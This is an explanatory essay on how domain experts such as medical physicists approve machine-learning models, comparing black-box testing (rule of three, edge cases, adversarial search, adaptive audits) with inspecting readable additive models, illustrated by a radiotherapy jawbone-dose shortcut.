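# Approving a machine-learning model: questioning it from outside or inspecting its structure

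## What a domain expert approves, and two ways to examine a model

Before an organisation uses a machine-learning model, it often needs approval from an expert in the field, who usually did not build the model. This approver may be a physician in a clinic, a credit officer in a bank, or, in a radiotherapy department, the medical physicist responsible for the accuracy of radiation treatment. The approver's sign-off is a recorded decision that the organisation may use the model for a stated purpose.

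An approver can examine the model in two ways. Questioning it from outside means choosing inputs and looking for wrong answers using only the outputs. Inspecting its structure means reading the effects, rules or weights that produce those answers. Engineers describe these as black-box and white-box access. The two methods expose different faults and require different skills, so an approver can have good reasons to prefer one.

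### Who takes part in an approval

The developer picks the data and trains the model. A statistical validator, often a data scientist from another project, checks the technical work and measures how well the predictions match known outcomes. The domain expert knows how the predictions will affect a patient or a borrower. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which does not cover generative AI, includes "effective challenge" in sound practice at a bank, meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise and independence, and enough standing to get a model changed, a combination one person seldom has.

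*Beyond Explainability*, by Burt, Shirrell and colleagues, lists domain experts among five roles in managing a model's risk, but it assigns review duties only to data owners, data scientists, validators and legal staff. Medicine tends to give domain experts more say. *Uniqueness of Medical Data Mining* (2019) describes a two-stage validation in which a data miner first measures accuracy and medical experts then make the final decision. If a model linked income to flu resistance, for instance, a physician would reject the link even if it held in the data.

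A domain expert knows which behaviour would be wrong in practice. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners and sorted the people around a model into builders, breakers and consumers. Domain experts are among the breakers because they can spot false correlations and say which errors would be catastrophic, neither of which an accuracy figure shows. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) reports on a company whose chest X-ray product originally covered six pathologies. After hospital professionals and medical annotators reviewed the model's output, the company dropped two.

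The expert's agreement is often necessary but not sufficient. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* presents a checklist for Britain's National Health Service that a clinical lead completes with colleagues from safety, nursing and IT, while the hospital trust's existing governance bodies make the final decision. The agreement is also limited in scope. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that the approval name the intended use, the eligible population and the prohibited uses, so a physician's approval for adults in an emergency department does not cover children.

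Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, give an example of what an expert can know that a test set does not contain. A model sorts head-and-neck treatment requests, sending feasible ones to automated planning and impossible ones to a physicist. One request asks for 66.5 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) to 95% of the target while holding the jawbone to 53.1 Gy. No plan can meet this request, because 7.8 cubic centimetres of jawbone must receive the full dose. If every training request that broke the jawbone goal also broke a separate cap on the hottest spot, the model can learn to check the cap and ignore the jawbone. This rule is a shortcut, which works on the training data and on any test drawn from the same records but fails in use. A physicist who knows that jawbone problems also occur alone has a reason to test the model on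 one.

### How far inside an examiner can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor design inputs and study the outputs. White-box access also opens the weights (the numbers that set the strength of each connection in a network), the activations (the numbers its units output for a given input) and the gradients, which show how the output would change if an input or weight changed slightly. Grey-box access gives a partial view of these internals. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code and documentation. An approver should not overlook this last kind, because a count could show that jawbone violations never occurred alone in the training data, which would reveal the risk of a shortcut without querying the model.

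Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, order levels of access from the predicted label to the raw score and then through the hidden layers, from the output inward. Even adding the score to the label helps, because it shows how close a "no" came to being a "yes". The benefit of further access depended on the task. More queries and a larger auditing model mattered more than access for estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, but access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another.

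Approvers often cannot choose their level of access to a model. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) points out that many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns predictions. *AAPM Task Group Report 332* (Smith, Blasi and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance to medical physicists who must independently validate closed vendor systems, including the machine-learning algorithms already common in treatment planning software. Questioning a model from outside does have one solid advantage, which is that query results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). An approver can tell that the model gave a wrong answer without interpreting its weights.

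### Kinds of question

The approver starts with ordinary cases, feeding in the sort of request that arrives every day and comparing the model's answer with a known one. This shows whether the model can do routine work, but a model that has learned a shortcut can pass this test more easily than any other. The approver then tries edge cases, which are rare or extreme inputs that could still occur in real use, such as a target that overlaps an unusually large piece of jawbone. Choosing them well takes clinical experience more than statistical skill.

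A one-input change test compares the model's answers before and after a single input is changed. In the impossible request above, with every other goal respected, raising the jawbone limit from 53.1 to 70 Gy removes the conflict, so the verdict should switch from "escalate" to "plan". A model that does not use the jawbone limit will give the same verdict both times. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), written for language software, separates tests with known answers from two kinds of comparison, those where a change should leave the output the same and those where it should move the output in a stated direction. An expert can make these comparisons without knowing the correct answer, but needs a correct expectation of whether and how the output should change, and experts have many such expectations. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*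 (2021) shows this with a heartbeat that a model had labelled as supraventricular ectopic, an abnormal type for which narrowness is one sign. Stretching the beat should move the model's output toward normal, and it did.

A sweep moves one input across its whole range and plots the model's answers. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, draw a separate curve for each case because an average curve can mislead. If a drug raises the score by 1 in half the patients and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average curve is flat and the drug seems to have no effect. Sweeps and one-input changes can both describe people who do not exist. A stroke patient's clinical syndrome follows largely from the neurological deficits, so changing the syndrome alone produces a patient no physician will meet, and a strange answer about that patient may be weak evidence against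 the model.

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone searched for because they make the model fail. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) cites work in which an imperceptible change to a photograph could make a network label a tomato as a dog. Some searches only query the model, while others follow its gradients and so need access to its internals. An adversarial example can therefore be an outside test built with inside knowledge. A physician may care less about a failure that depends on precisely altered pixels than about an ordinary edge case, while a credit officer may care more about adversarial inputs because applicants have a motive to find them.

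### Effects, weights and extracted features

People use "structure" for very different things, and the difference decides whether inspection is something an approver can do at all.

The most accessible kind is the set of effects or rules in a readable model, one built so that a person can read everything it computes. Guidotti and colleagues name decision trees, rules and linear models as the recognised types. An additive model belongs with them. Its score is a sum of separate effects, each of which fits on a graph:

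score = constant + effect of age + effect of blood pressure + … + effect of age and blood pressure together

Many risk models do this sum in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 20% risk of death means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and log-odds of −1.39. If a fault subtracts 1.0 from the score, the size of the error Liu and Yang planted for some subgroups of stroke patients, the log-odds fall to −2.39, the odds to 0.092 and the predicted risk to 8.4%. The same fault lowers a predicted risk of 50% to 27%. Subtracting 1.0 always multiplies the odds by about 0.37, but the change in risk depends on the patient's starting risk.

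One of the model types Liu and Yang trained was an additive model with 25 inputs and at most 10 pairs of inputs, so a physician could look at every graph. Such graphs make it easy to spot an effect that runs the wrong way, as in the well-known pneumonia model in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. But Hong and colleagues note that linear models with many variables, trees with many nodes and long rule lists are hard to read even though nothing in them is hidden. In an ordered rule list, a reader cannot interpret the tenth rule alone, because it applies only when the first nine do not.

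The raw weights of a trained network completely describe what it does, as Nusrat and Nusrat say, but people rarely read them directly. The smallest networks in their study have eight inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output, which makes 433 numbers. Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result on only if it is positive. Suppose one unit has a weight of 2.0 on the lowest spinal cord dose achievable for the patient, −2.0 on the cord limit in the request, and a constant of −0.6. The network receives doses in tens of gray, so this unit outputs zero unless the limit is more than 3 Gy below what is achievable. If no other unit responds to smaller shortfalls, the network misses requests that are impossible by 1 or 2 Gy. A physicist would object at once if this were put into words, but in the weights it appears as three numbers among 433, and their effect on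 the verdict depends on the next layer.

Researchers also extract features from a network's activations by looking for patterns that recur with a recognisable property of the input. They name each pattern, but the name is an interpretation that someone has to test. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that such techniques require a deep understanding of model internals and specialised software. They say that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which a list of active pixels does not show.

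An approver working without help can usually judge only the effects or rules of a readable model. A specialist or another AI system has to translate weights and extracted features into terms the approver understands, and the approver then judges that translation.

### LIME and SHAP mostly work by asking questions

A post-hoc explanation is a description of a model made after training, and it may not match what the model computes. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, produce bar charts showing which inputs raised or lowered a prediction. These charts often summarize the model's outputs on many queries, although they look like a view of its internal structure.

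Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to treat the model as a black box. The method takes one case, say a patient whom the model labels as having flu, and makes many altered copies with some components removed. It runs the model on each copy and gives more weight to copies close to the original. Then it fits a small linear model to the outputs, whose coefficients are shown as the bars. This linear model is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates another, and it holds only near that case. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the original model is highly nonlinear even near that case.

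*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between a model's average prediction and its prediction for one case among the inputs. It reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the expected score, and averages each input's changes over every possible order. Suppose the average score is −2.0 in log-odds. Knowing only the patient's age makes it −1.0, knowing only that the patient is unconscious makes it −1.5, and knowing both makes it 0. Age adds 1.0 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes second, so its share is 1.25. Unconsciousness gets 0.75. The method guarantees that the shares add up to the full 2.0, but they don't show that the two inputs together add 0.5 more than the sum of their separate effects.

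The Kernel SHAP variant estimates these shares from queries alone. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes it formally as a linear model fitted to the answers on altered inputs, so it is closely related to LIME. Linear SHAP instead reads the coefficients of a linear model, and Deep SHAP works backwards through a network's layers. An approver who receives a SHAP chart should therefore ask which variant produced it. The word "inspection" can also mislead, because Guidotti and colleagues use "black box inspection" for a group of methods that includes sweeps, which vary an input and plot the response.

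Query-based explanations can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a text classifier that was right on 94% of held-out documents about Christianity or atheism. The bars showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. This shortcut was not apparent from the accuracy figure.

### Failure, its cause, and whatever else is wrong

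An approver may want to know whether the model fails, why it fails, or whether anything else is wrong with it. People confuse these three questions, but evidence that settles one can leave the others unanswered.

If the model sends even one impossible request to automated planning, the physicist can see that it has failed without knowing how it works. Finding the cause is harder. Orgad and colleagues argue that standard evaluations detect failures but cannot explain where they come from. This is true of a plain test score but too strong for questioning in general, since a well-chosen pair of queries can show that the jawbone limit has no effect on a verdict. The approver needs to know the cause to judge how widely the model fails. A model that errs only within a fraction of a gray of the threshold might be tolerable, but one that ignores the jawbone limit altogether is not.

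Sometimes the approver cannot tell whether a surprising pattern is a fault. Liu and Yang warn that a model may have learned noise, and that a faithful description of the model will include that noise. Deciding whether an odd effect is real requires data about patients, even when the approver can see the effect clearly in the model.

The hardest question to answer is whether anything else is wrong. The sign-off depends on it, because the signature covers every case within the stated purpose, including those nobody tried. Finding and repairing the jawbone fault gives no information about the spinal cord rule. Correct answers on tested cases help only as far as the approver has reason to believe that the model behaves similarly on the cases between them.

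## What a limited number of questions can prove

If an approver tests a model on 1,000 cases and finds no wrong answers, that is some evidence about the untested cases. Its strength depends on how the approver chose the 1,000. If the approver drew them at random from the cases the model will handle in use, elementary probability is enough to calculate how strong the evidence is.

### Clean runs and the rule of three

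Suppose a fault makes the model wrong on a share p of cases. One random case misses the fault with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent, the probability that all n of them miss it is the product of n such factors:

probability of missing the fault = (1 − p)^n

If a fault affects 0.1% of cases, an approver who runs 1,000 tests has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of seeing no failures. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that the first failure appears after 1,000 tests on average, but that a 95% chance of seeing one takes about 3,000 tests and a 99% chance about 4,600.

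After a clean run, the approver can solve the formula for p to find which failure rates are implausible. Setting the probability of a clean run to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 patients. After 1,000 clean tests, an approver can have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%, meaning that a model with a higher rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time.

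The rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk, not a best estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, imagine a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to beds without monitoring and sees no harm. The rule still allows a risk of 3%, while their formula for a best estimate, 2/(5n) for n patients, gives 0.4%. The estimate is more useful for comparing two models, but the bound matters more for approval because the approver needs to know how bad the model could still be.

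Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, apply the same arithmetic to software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. To show with 95% confidence that the software misses at most 5% of minors, a tester needs about 60 minors and no errors. A bound of 0.5% requires about 600 minors, and 0.2% about 1,500. They reach zero errors by setting the age threshold just above the highest estimate for any minor in the test. In a simulation with 600 minors, one outlier pushed the threshold to 26.9 years, and 29% of adults aged 18 to 50 then needed a manual check. They concede that choosing the threshold after the test can make the software look more reliable than it is. An approver faces the same problem when a developer repairs a model and reruns the old cases, because passing those cases the second time is little evidence that the model will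 handle new ones correctly.

The tests also have to be independent. If 1,000 treatment requests come from 50 patients, and each patient's 20 requests are near copies of one another, the approver has closer to 50 independent tests, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 6%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a way to check how much doubts about independence should lower the confidence gained from failure-free runs. One of its examples is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Even if the tests are independent, 99% confidence in that target requires about 46,000 failure-free runs.

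Only cases in which the error could occur count towards n. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore counts critical fields and sets a separate limit for each kind of critical error. To be 95% confident that five such limits all hold, an approver can require 99% confidence in each, which raises the number of error-free instances needed for a 0.1% limit from about 3,000 to about 4,600 per error type. Each subgroup also needs its own count. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff apply the rule of three to age and sex groups within a trial. If 3,000 error-free tests include only 60 children, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1% overall but 5% for children.

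Very strict reliability targets require an impractical number of test runs. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing could not establish the reliability such software needs. Ray and Thakkar (2026) calculate in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that establishing a limit of one failure in a billion runs would take three billion runs without a failure. They also show that if someone can prove the program never fails outside a region containing 0.1% of use, three million failure-free runs inside that region are enough. Such a proof requires reading the program, so an approver who sees only outputs cannot reduce the number of runs this way.

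### Shortcuts that random tests cannot expose

All these figures assume that the test cases resemble the cases in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then used by someone who drives only in snow. Let ε be the share of test cases that set off a fault, δ the share in use, and L the extra loss the fault causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one and proves that, after m random tests, any estimate of the risk in use has an average error of at least

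(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

for one of the two. If 0.1% of test cases have snow and the unsafe car fails always in snow and never elsewhere, δ and L are both 1. A thousand tests then leave an average error of at least 9 percentage points. More tests reduce this minimum as long as ε is above zero. If ε is exactly zero, the second factor equals 1 for every m and further testing achieves nothing.

An approver may be unable to tell a shortcut from the correct rule, however many tests they run. Let f be the correct rule, g the shortcut, and S the set of cases that the test distribution can produce. Suppose f(x) = g(x) for every x in S. Every test case lies in S, so after n tests the approver has the same list of questions and answers whichever rule the model has learned. Any method of deciding from that list must therefore approve both models or reject both, however large n is.

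Choosing each question based on earlier answers does not help either, as long as every question stays within S. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) gives the reason in a lemma. The first question is the same for both models because there are no earlier answers to influence it. Both models give the same answer, so the second question is also the same, and so on to the last.

The head-and-neck requests described earlier are a clinical example. A request is impossible if either the jawbone goal or the cap on the hottest spot cannot be met, but the shortcut checks only the cap.

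| Jawbone goal | Hot-spot cap | Correct verdict | Shortcut's verdict | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| achievable | achievable | plan | plan | yes |
| achievable | impossible | escalate | escalate | yes |
| impossible | impossible | escalate | escalate | yes |
| impossible | achievable | escalate | plan | never |

Developers usually set aside part of their records for testing, so the fourth row is missing from both the training set and the test set. A model with the shortcut can score 100% on such a test, which is why Nusrat and Nusrat could plant a shortcut in a radiotherapy experiment. Casper and colleagues warn that testing data can reinforce a bias in the dataset, and this is an extreme case. One question from the fourth row would be enough to distinguish the two rules.

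### Chosen cases in place of a full list

There are too many possible cases to test every one, though doing so would solve the problem. A model with 25 yes/no inputs has 2^25 = 33,554,432 combinations. A physician who judged one answer a minute, day and night, would need 64 years. Numerical inputs add even more cases. Eight inputs with only ten values each give 100 million. As Casper and colleagues point out, examiners have to rely on rules of thumb about which inputs are relevant.

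An expert who suspects a particular fault can skip most of the list. The physicist who doubts that the model uses the jawbone limit can run the one-input change test described earlier. If the model gives the same verdict at 53.1 Gy and at 70 Gy, at least one answer is wrong. The physicist then needs only two questions and no statistics to find a fault that a million draws from the records would have missed.

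A change of verdict is weaker evidence. It shows that the limit matters somewhere between 53.1 and 70 Gy for this patient, but the model may switch at the wrong point. The physicist can find that point by repeatedly asking about the midpoint of the remaining interval. If the model switches only once, eight more questions narrow the 16.9 Gy interval to less than 0.1 Gy. The physicist can then compare that point with the lowest dose that treatment can achieve, but the model may switch at a different point for other patients.

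A case outside the test distribution, like any altered input, must be one that could occur. It has no recorded outcome, so the expert has to judge the model's answer from their own knowledge. For the jawbone, that knowledge is physics and geometry, which leave little room for dispute. A credit officer who invents an applicant with a high income and no bank account may have only a hunch about the right decision.

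Chosen cases also give no failure rate by themselves. If a model fails on ten of twelve cases that a physicist picked for their difficulty, it does not follow that it fails on 83% of requests. Nor do twelve correct answers justify a bound of 3/12, because the rule of three requires random draws. To get a rate, the approver has to know how common the difficult cases are. A decomposition that Ray and Thakkar use does the rest:

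failure rate from a region = share of use in the region × failure rate inside it

If jawbone conflicts occur alone in 2% of requests and the model misses all of them, this fault makes it fail on 2% of requests. The same formula makes clean results more informative. If the approver draws 300 random cases from a region that holds 1% of use and the model gets them all right, the failure rate inside the region is below about 1%, so the region contributes at most 0.01% to the overall rate. Reaching that figure by sampling from all use would take 30,000 clean tests.

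### Searching for adversarial examples

When nobody has a particular fault in mind, a program can search for one. One method works directly from the model's outputs. It starts with a case the model gets right, tries many small changes, and keeps the one that moves the score furthest towards a wrong answer. It then repeats this from the changed case until the model gets the answer wrong. Another method trains a surrogate model on the real model's answers, uses the surrogate's gradients to find inputs that make it fail, and then tries those inputs on the real model. Casper and colleagues classify both methods as possible with black-box access.

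With access to the model's gradients, a program can move every input slightly in its harmful direction at once, then recalculate and repeat. Without that access, it can estimate the gradients from the model's outputs by nudging one input at a time. This takes 26 queries per step for a model with 25 inputs, which is easily manageable, but about 150,000 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. More efficient searches need fewer queries, but for images they still take much more computation than using the gradients directly.

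The search succeeds where random testing fails because it makes many small changes that all push the score in the same direction. Suppose the photograph's 150,000 inputs run from 0 to 1, and raising any one of them slightly changes the score by 0.001 times the increase, upwards for some inputs and downwards for others. Shifting each input by 0.002 in its harmful direction adds 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.3 to the score, which is enough to turn a score of −0.2 positive and flip the answer. If the program chose the directions at random, most of the shifts would cancel and the score would typically move by less than 0.001. The picture looks the same to a person in either case. An approver could test the photograph with random noise of this size for years without finding the failure.

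Casper and colleagues judge gradient-based searches more efficient and more reliable at finding unusual failures. They also argue that a model deserves more confidence if it has withstood such a search than if it has faced only weaker ones. Still, an unsuccessful search does not prove that no adversarial example exists, since it may have started from the wrong cases or stopped too early.

A successful search proves that the model can fail, but not how often it will. Ray and Thakkar give the example of a terrain warning system for aircraft. Testers find a combination of altitude, descent rate and distance from the ground at which the warning comes too late for a safe recovery. This proves the fault exists, but the authority still has to find out how often aircraft get into that situation. In the photograph example, the harmful pattern of shifts might never arise by accident. In lending, however,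 past frequency is a poor guide, because an applicant who learns which false entry gets a loan approved can repeat it and tell others.

The cause also remains unknown, because a search often changes many inputs at once. If the search altered five fields of a loan application, the approver can restore each field separately and use five questions to test which restorations bring back the correct answer. This narrows down the cause for that application, but it doesn't reveal the rule behind the error or how many other applicants the error affects.

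### How many questions an adaptive audit needs

In an adaptive audit, each question can depend on the answers so far. How many questions this can save depends mainly on what the auditor already knows about the model's form.

Take an additive model with 25 yes/no inputs and effects for single inputs and pairs. The approver asks for the score, in log-odds, of a patient with "no" for every input, then of the 25 patients with one "yes" and the 300 patients with two. The effect of a single input is its patient's score minus the first score. The effect of a pair is

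score(both) − score(first only) − score(second only) + score(neither)

These 326 answers determine the model's output on all 33 million combinations, but only if the model has this form. If it also contains an effect that appears only when three inputs are "yes" together, the 326 answers do not reveal it.

Yan and Zhang studied a harder version, in which a regulator sees only a lender's yes/no decisions and must estimate the gap between two groups' approval rates to within ε. With random applicants, the number of queries needed is proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error quadruples the number of queries. Estimating the gap to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 4,800 applicants per group if both approval rates are near one half. The number of tests needed to find a single failure grows only as 1/p, where p is the failure rate.

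If the lender's model is linear and each group's inputs follow a known normal distribution, the regulator may need fewer queries than random sampling requires. Yan and Zhang's algorithm starts from the group's average applicant and moves along one standardised direction at a time, halving the interval until it finds where the decision flips. These points reveal the relative sizes of the weights, from which the algorithm calculates the approval rate. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Using either this method or random sampling, whichever needs fewer queries, takes about min(d, 1/ε²) queries, apart from logarithmic factors. Yan and Zhang prove that no method can use substantially fewer in this setting.

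For 25 inputs and an error of 2 percentage points, the algorithm's steps total about 750 queries per group. That is far fewer than 4,800, but some of those queries lie nearly 200,000 standard deviations from the average applicant, and a real lender's system would probably reject them as invalid. The guarantee also holds only for linear models, whereas random sampling works for any model as long as the applicants are representative.

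For sufficiently flexible families of models, the advantage over random sampling can disappear. Yan and Zhang prove that every such family contains a model for which, on some population, random sampling is close to the best possible method. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves a lower bound for audits that compare many groups, and this bound also rises with the complexity of the family. Srivastava finds a similar limit in the search for faults. If the failing inputs are scattered so that earlier answers don't help locate them, 100 adaptive questions have at most a 10% chance of hitting a fault that affects 0.1% of inputs. A deliberately hidden trigger can be even harder to find.

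Later methods try to rely less on an accurate copy of the model. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024) estimates fairness measures without first reconstructing the model. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) builds approximate copies but uses them only to rank which questions to ask next, so a poor copy does less damage. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), the model's owner carries out most of the evaluations and proves a statistical claim to an auditor, who checks far fewer. The claim covers only the kinds of cases that the agreed generator produces, so combinations of inputs that it never produces stay untested.

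Yan and Zhang also consider a company that changes its model after the audit while keeping every answer the auditor saw. In their example, the family of models allows any pattern of decisions on n applicants in one group. A few random queries are enough to estimate the gap to within 25 percentage points, but guarding against a later change takes a number of queries proportional to n. An auditor who has checked half the applicants cannot rule out different decisions on all the others, which could move the gap by 50 points. A hospital can face the same problem without any bad intent. If a vendor updates an approved model, its verdicts on other requests may change even if it still gives the same answers to the physicist's old questions.

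## What a full view of the structure can prove

An approver who can read a model's structure can sometimes check every possible case at once, including cases that appear in no record. This is easiest with additive models.

### Why the graphs of an additive model are complete

An additive model with pairwise terms computes

score = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here β₀ is a constant, x_j is the value of input j, f_j is the effect of that input alone, and f_ij is the extra effect of inputs i and j together. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues draw each f_j as a curve and each f_ij as a heat map, a grid whose colours show what each combination of two values adds to the score.

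A model with 25 inputs has 25 curves and at most 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 heat maps. A patient's score is the constant plus one value read from each graph, so the constant and these graphs determine the model's answer for every possible patient. If the answer for some patient is wrong, the constant or at least one graph must be wrong.

For yes/no inputs, the 326 questions described earlier give the same information, but an outside examiner has to assume that the model has this form, while someone who reads the formula can see that it does.

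The graphs also give limits that hold for all patients, which no random sample of patients could establish. In the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues trained, the age curve runs from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those aged 85 and over. Age can therefore change a patient's log-odds through this curve by at most about 0.6, which multiplies the odds of death by 1.8. The heat maps that involve age can add to this, and the approver can read their limits the same way.

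This form can express more than it might seem to. Under the protocol that Nusrat and Nusrat used, a head-and-neck request goes to a physicist if the coverage goal exceeds the hot-spot cap, if the spinal cord limit is below the lowest achievable dose, or if a goal names a missing structure. It also goes to a physicist if the coverage goal exceeds the jawbone limit and more than 0.1 cubic centimetres (cc) of jawbone must receive the full dose. That forced volume depends on two inputs, the jawbone volume inside the target and the size of the target. The following score reproduces the whole protocol. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and a positive score means "escalate":

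score = −1.5 + 2 [coverage goal > hot-spot cap] + 2 [cord limit < achievable cord dose] + 2 [missing structure] + [coverage goal > jawbone limit] + [forced jawbone volume > 0.1 cc]

Either jawbone condition alone leaves the score at −0.5, and the two together raise it to 0.5. No bracket uses more than two inputs, so four heat maps and one curve show the whole model. If a model of this form had learned to ignore the jawbone, the heat map for the coverage goal and the jawbone limit would be flat. The physicist would see the problem at once, although no test on the department's records could reveal it.

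### A wrong effect that nobody asked about

Suppose a model predicts the risk of death after a stroke from three yes/no inputs:

score = −3.0 + 0.8 (over 80) + 1.5 (unconscious) − 0.6 (kidney failure) + 0.5 (over 80 and unconscious)

Converting the scores from log-odds gives these risks:

| Patient | Without kidney failure | With kidney failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or under, conscious | 4.7% | 2.7% |
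| Over 80, conscious | 10.0% | 5.7% |
| 80 or under, unconscious | 18.2% | 10.9% |
| Over 80, unconscious | 45.0% | 31.0% |

A physician can notice the fault without suspecting it beforehand, because the graph for kidney failure slopes downwards and kidney failure should not protect stroke patients. Someone questioning the model from outside could easily miss it, because each prediction looks plausible on its own. For example, a risk of 31% seems reasonably high for an elderly, unconscious patient. They would find the fault only by changing the kidney failure input while keeping the others the same.

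With 25 inputs, an outside examiner could still run this test on every input, using 25 pairs of questions. The graphs have a bigger advantage when the wrong effect depends on a second input. If kidney failure raises the score by 0.6 in most patients but lowers it by 0.6 in patients with diabetes, all 25 comparisons will look right for a patient without diabetes. The heat map for kidney failure and diabetes shows the reversal directly, while an outside examiner with no reason to suspect that pair might have to test up to 300 pairs.

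The approver has to read each curve together with its heat maps. In the stroke model, a developer could give kidney failure a reassuring effect of +0.2 on its curve and −0.8 at both ages in the heat map of kidney failure and age, without changing any prediction. Caruana and colleagues fit the single effects first and then look for pairs in what remains, which makes this less likely to happen by accident.

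### Correlated inputs and equally accurate models

Correlated inputs cause a more stubborn ambiguity. Imagine that leg weakness and inability to walk are either both present or both absent in 99% of patients, and that three models divide their effect differently:

| Model | Effect of leg weakness | Effect of inability to walk | Patient with both | Patient who cannot walk but has no leg weakness |
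|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | −2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The three models give identical scores to 99% of patients, so their accuracy will be almost the same. A physician would probably accept A or B and reject C, in which leg weakness appears protective. But an odd graph does not always mean bad predictions for typical patients, and the flat curve for walking in model A does not mean that the ability to walk is unrelated to survival.

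The approver can still tell from the graphs which model they have, and this matters for the remaining 1%. Model C multiplies the odds of death by 20 for a patient who cannot walk because of a broken hip but has no leg weakness. If the records contain no such patients, the data cannot show which model is right, and the physician has to decide from clinical knowledge.

Statisticians call the set of models with nearly the lowest error the Rashomon set. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) cite work showing that a larger Rashomon set is more likely to contain readable models. They add that most methods reach similar accuracy on tabular data, where each input means something by itself. On the pneumonia data, the pairwise additive model gave a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a much less readable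 random forest. An approver who objects to a graph can therefore reasonably ask for another model of similar accuracy, or for physicians to edit the graph.

Inferring one model's structure from another's is also risky. According to Rudin and colleagues, the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. Because race was important in an approximation of COMPAS, ProPublica wrongly assumed that it was important in COMPAS itself. An approver who receives a readable approximation of a model has a complete account of only the approximation.

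### Graphs can be accurate about the model but wrong about patients

A graph shows exactly what the model computes, but the model may have learned something false. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, but the curve still covers that range, so the model's output for a heart rate of 80 is based on no patients. The age curve dips above 100, which Caruana and colleagues attribute to overfitting, because very few patients were that old. They recommend showing the number of patients behind each part of a curve. An approver should ask for these counts, because a curve can look just as convincing where there is no data.

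Even a well-supported curve shows only an association. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and high doses of some chemotherapy drugs raised the predicted risk. Patients receive those drugs because they are seriously ill, so withholding the drugs would not make them safer. A physician could approve this model for planning follow-up visits but not for choosing treatments.

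Some models have more graphs than anyone can check. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a physician could review in an afternoon. The readmission model has 4,456, which would take 74 hours at one minute each. Caruana and colleagues accept that experts cannot examine so many carefully, and suggest sorting them by importance. If importance is measured by how much overall accuracy falls when a term is removed, a term that endangers a few patients will be near the bottom of the list. Sorting by the largest contribution a term can make to any patient's prediction would bring it closer to the top.

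Small errors can also add up without any graph looking wrong. If 50 graphs each overstate the score by 0.05 for the same patient, the total error is 2.5, which turns a 5% risk into 39%. Comparing predictions with known outcomes catches this better than rereading the graphs.

### Formal verification of neural networks

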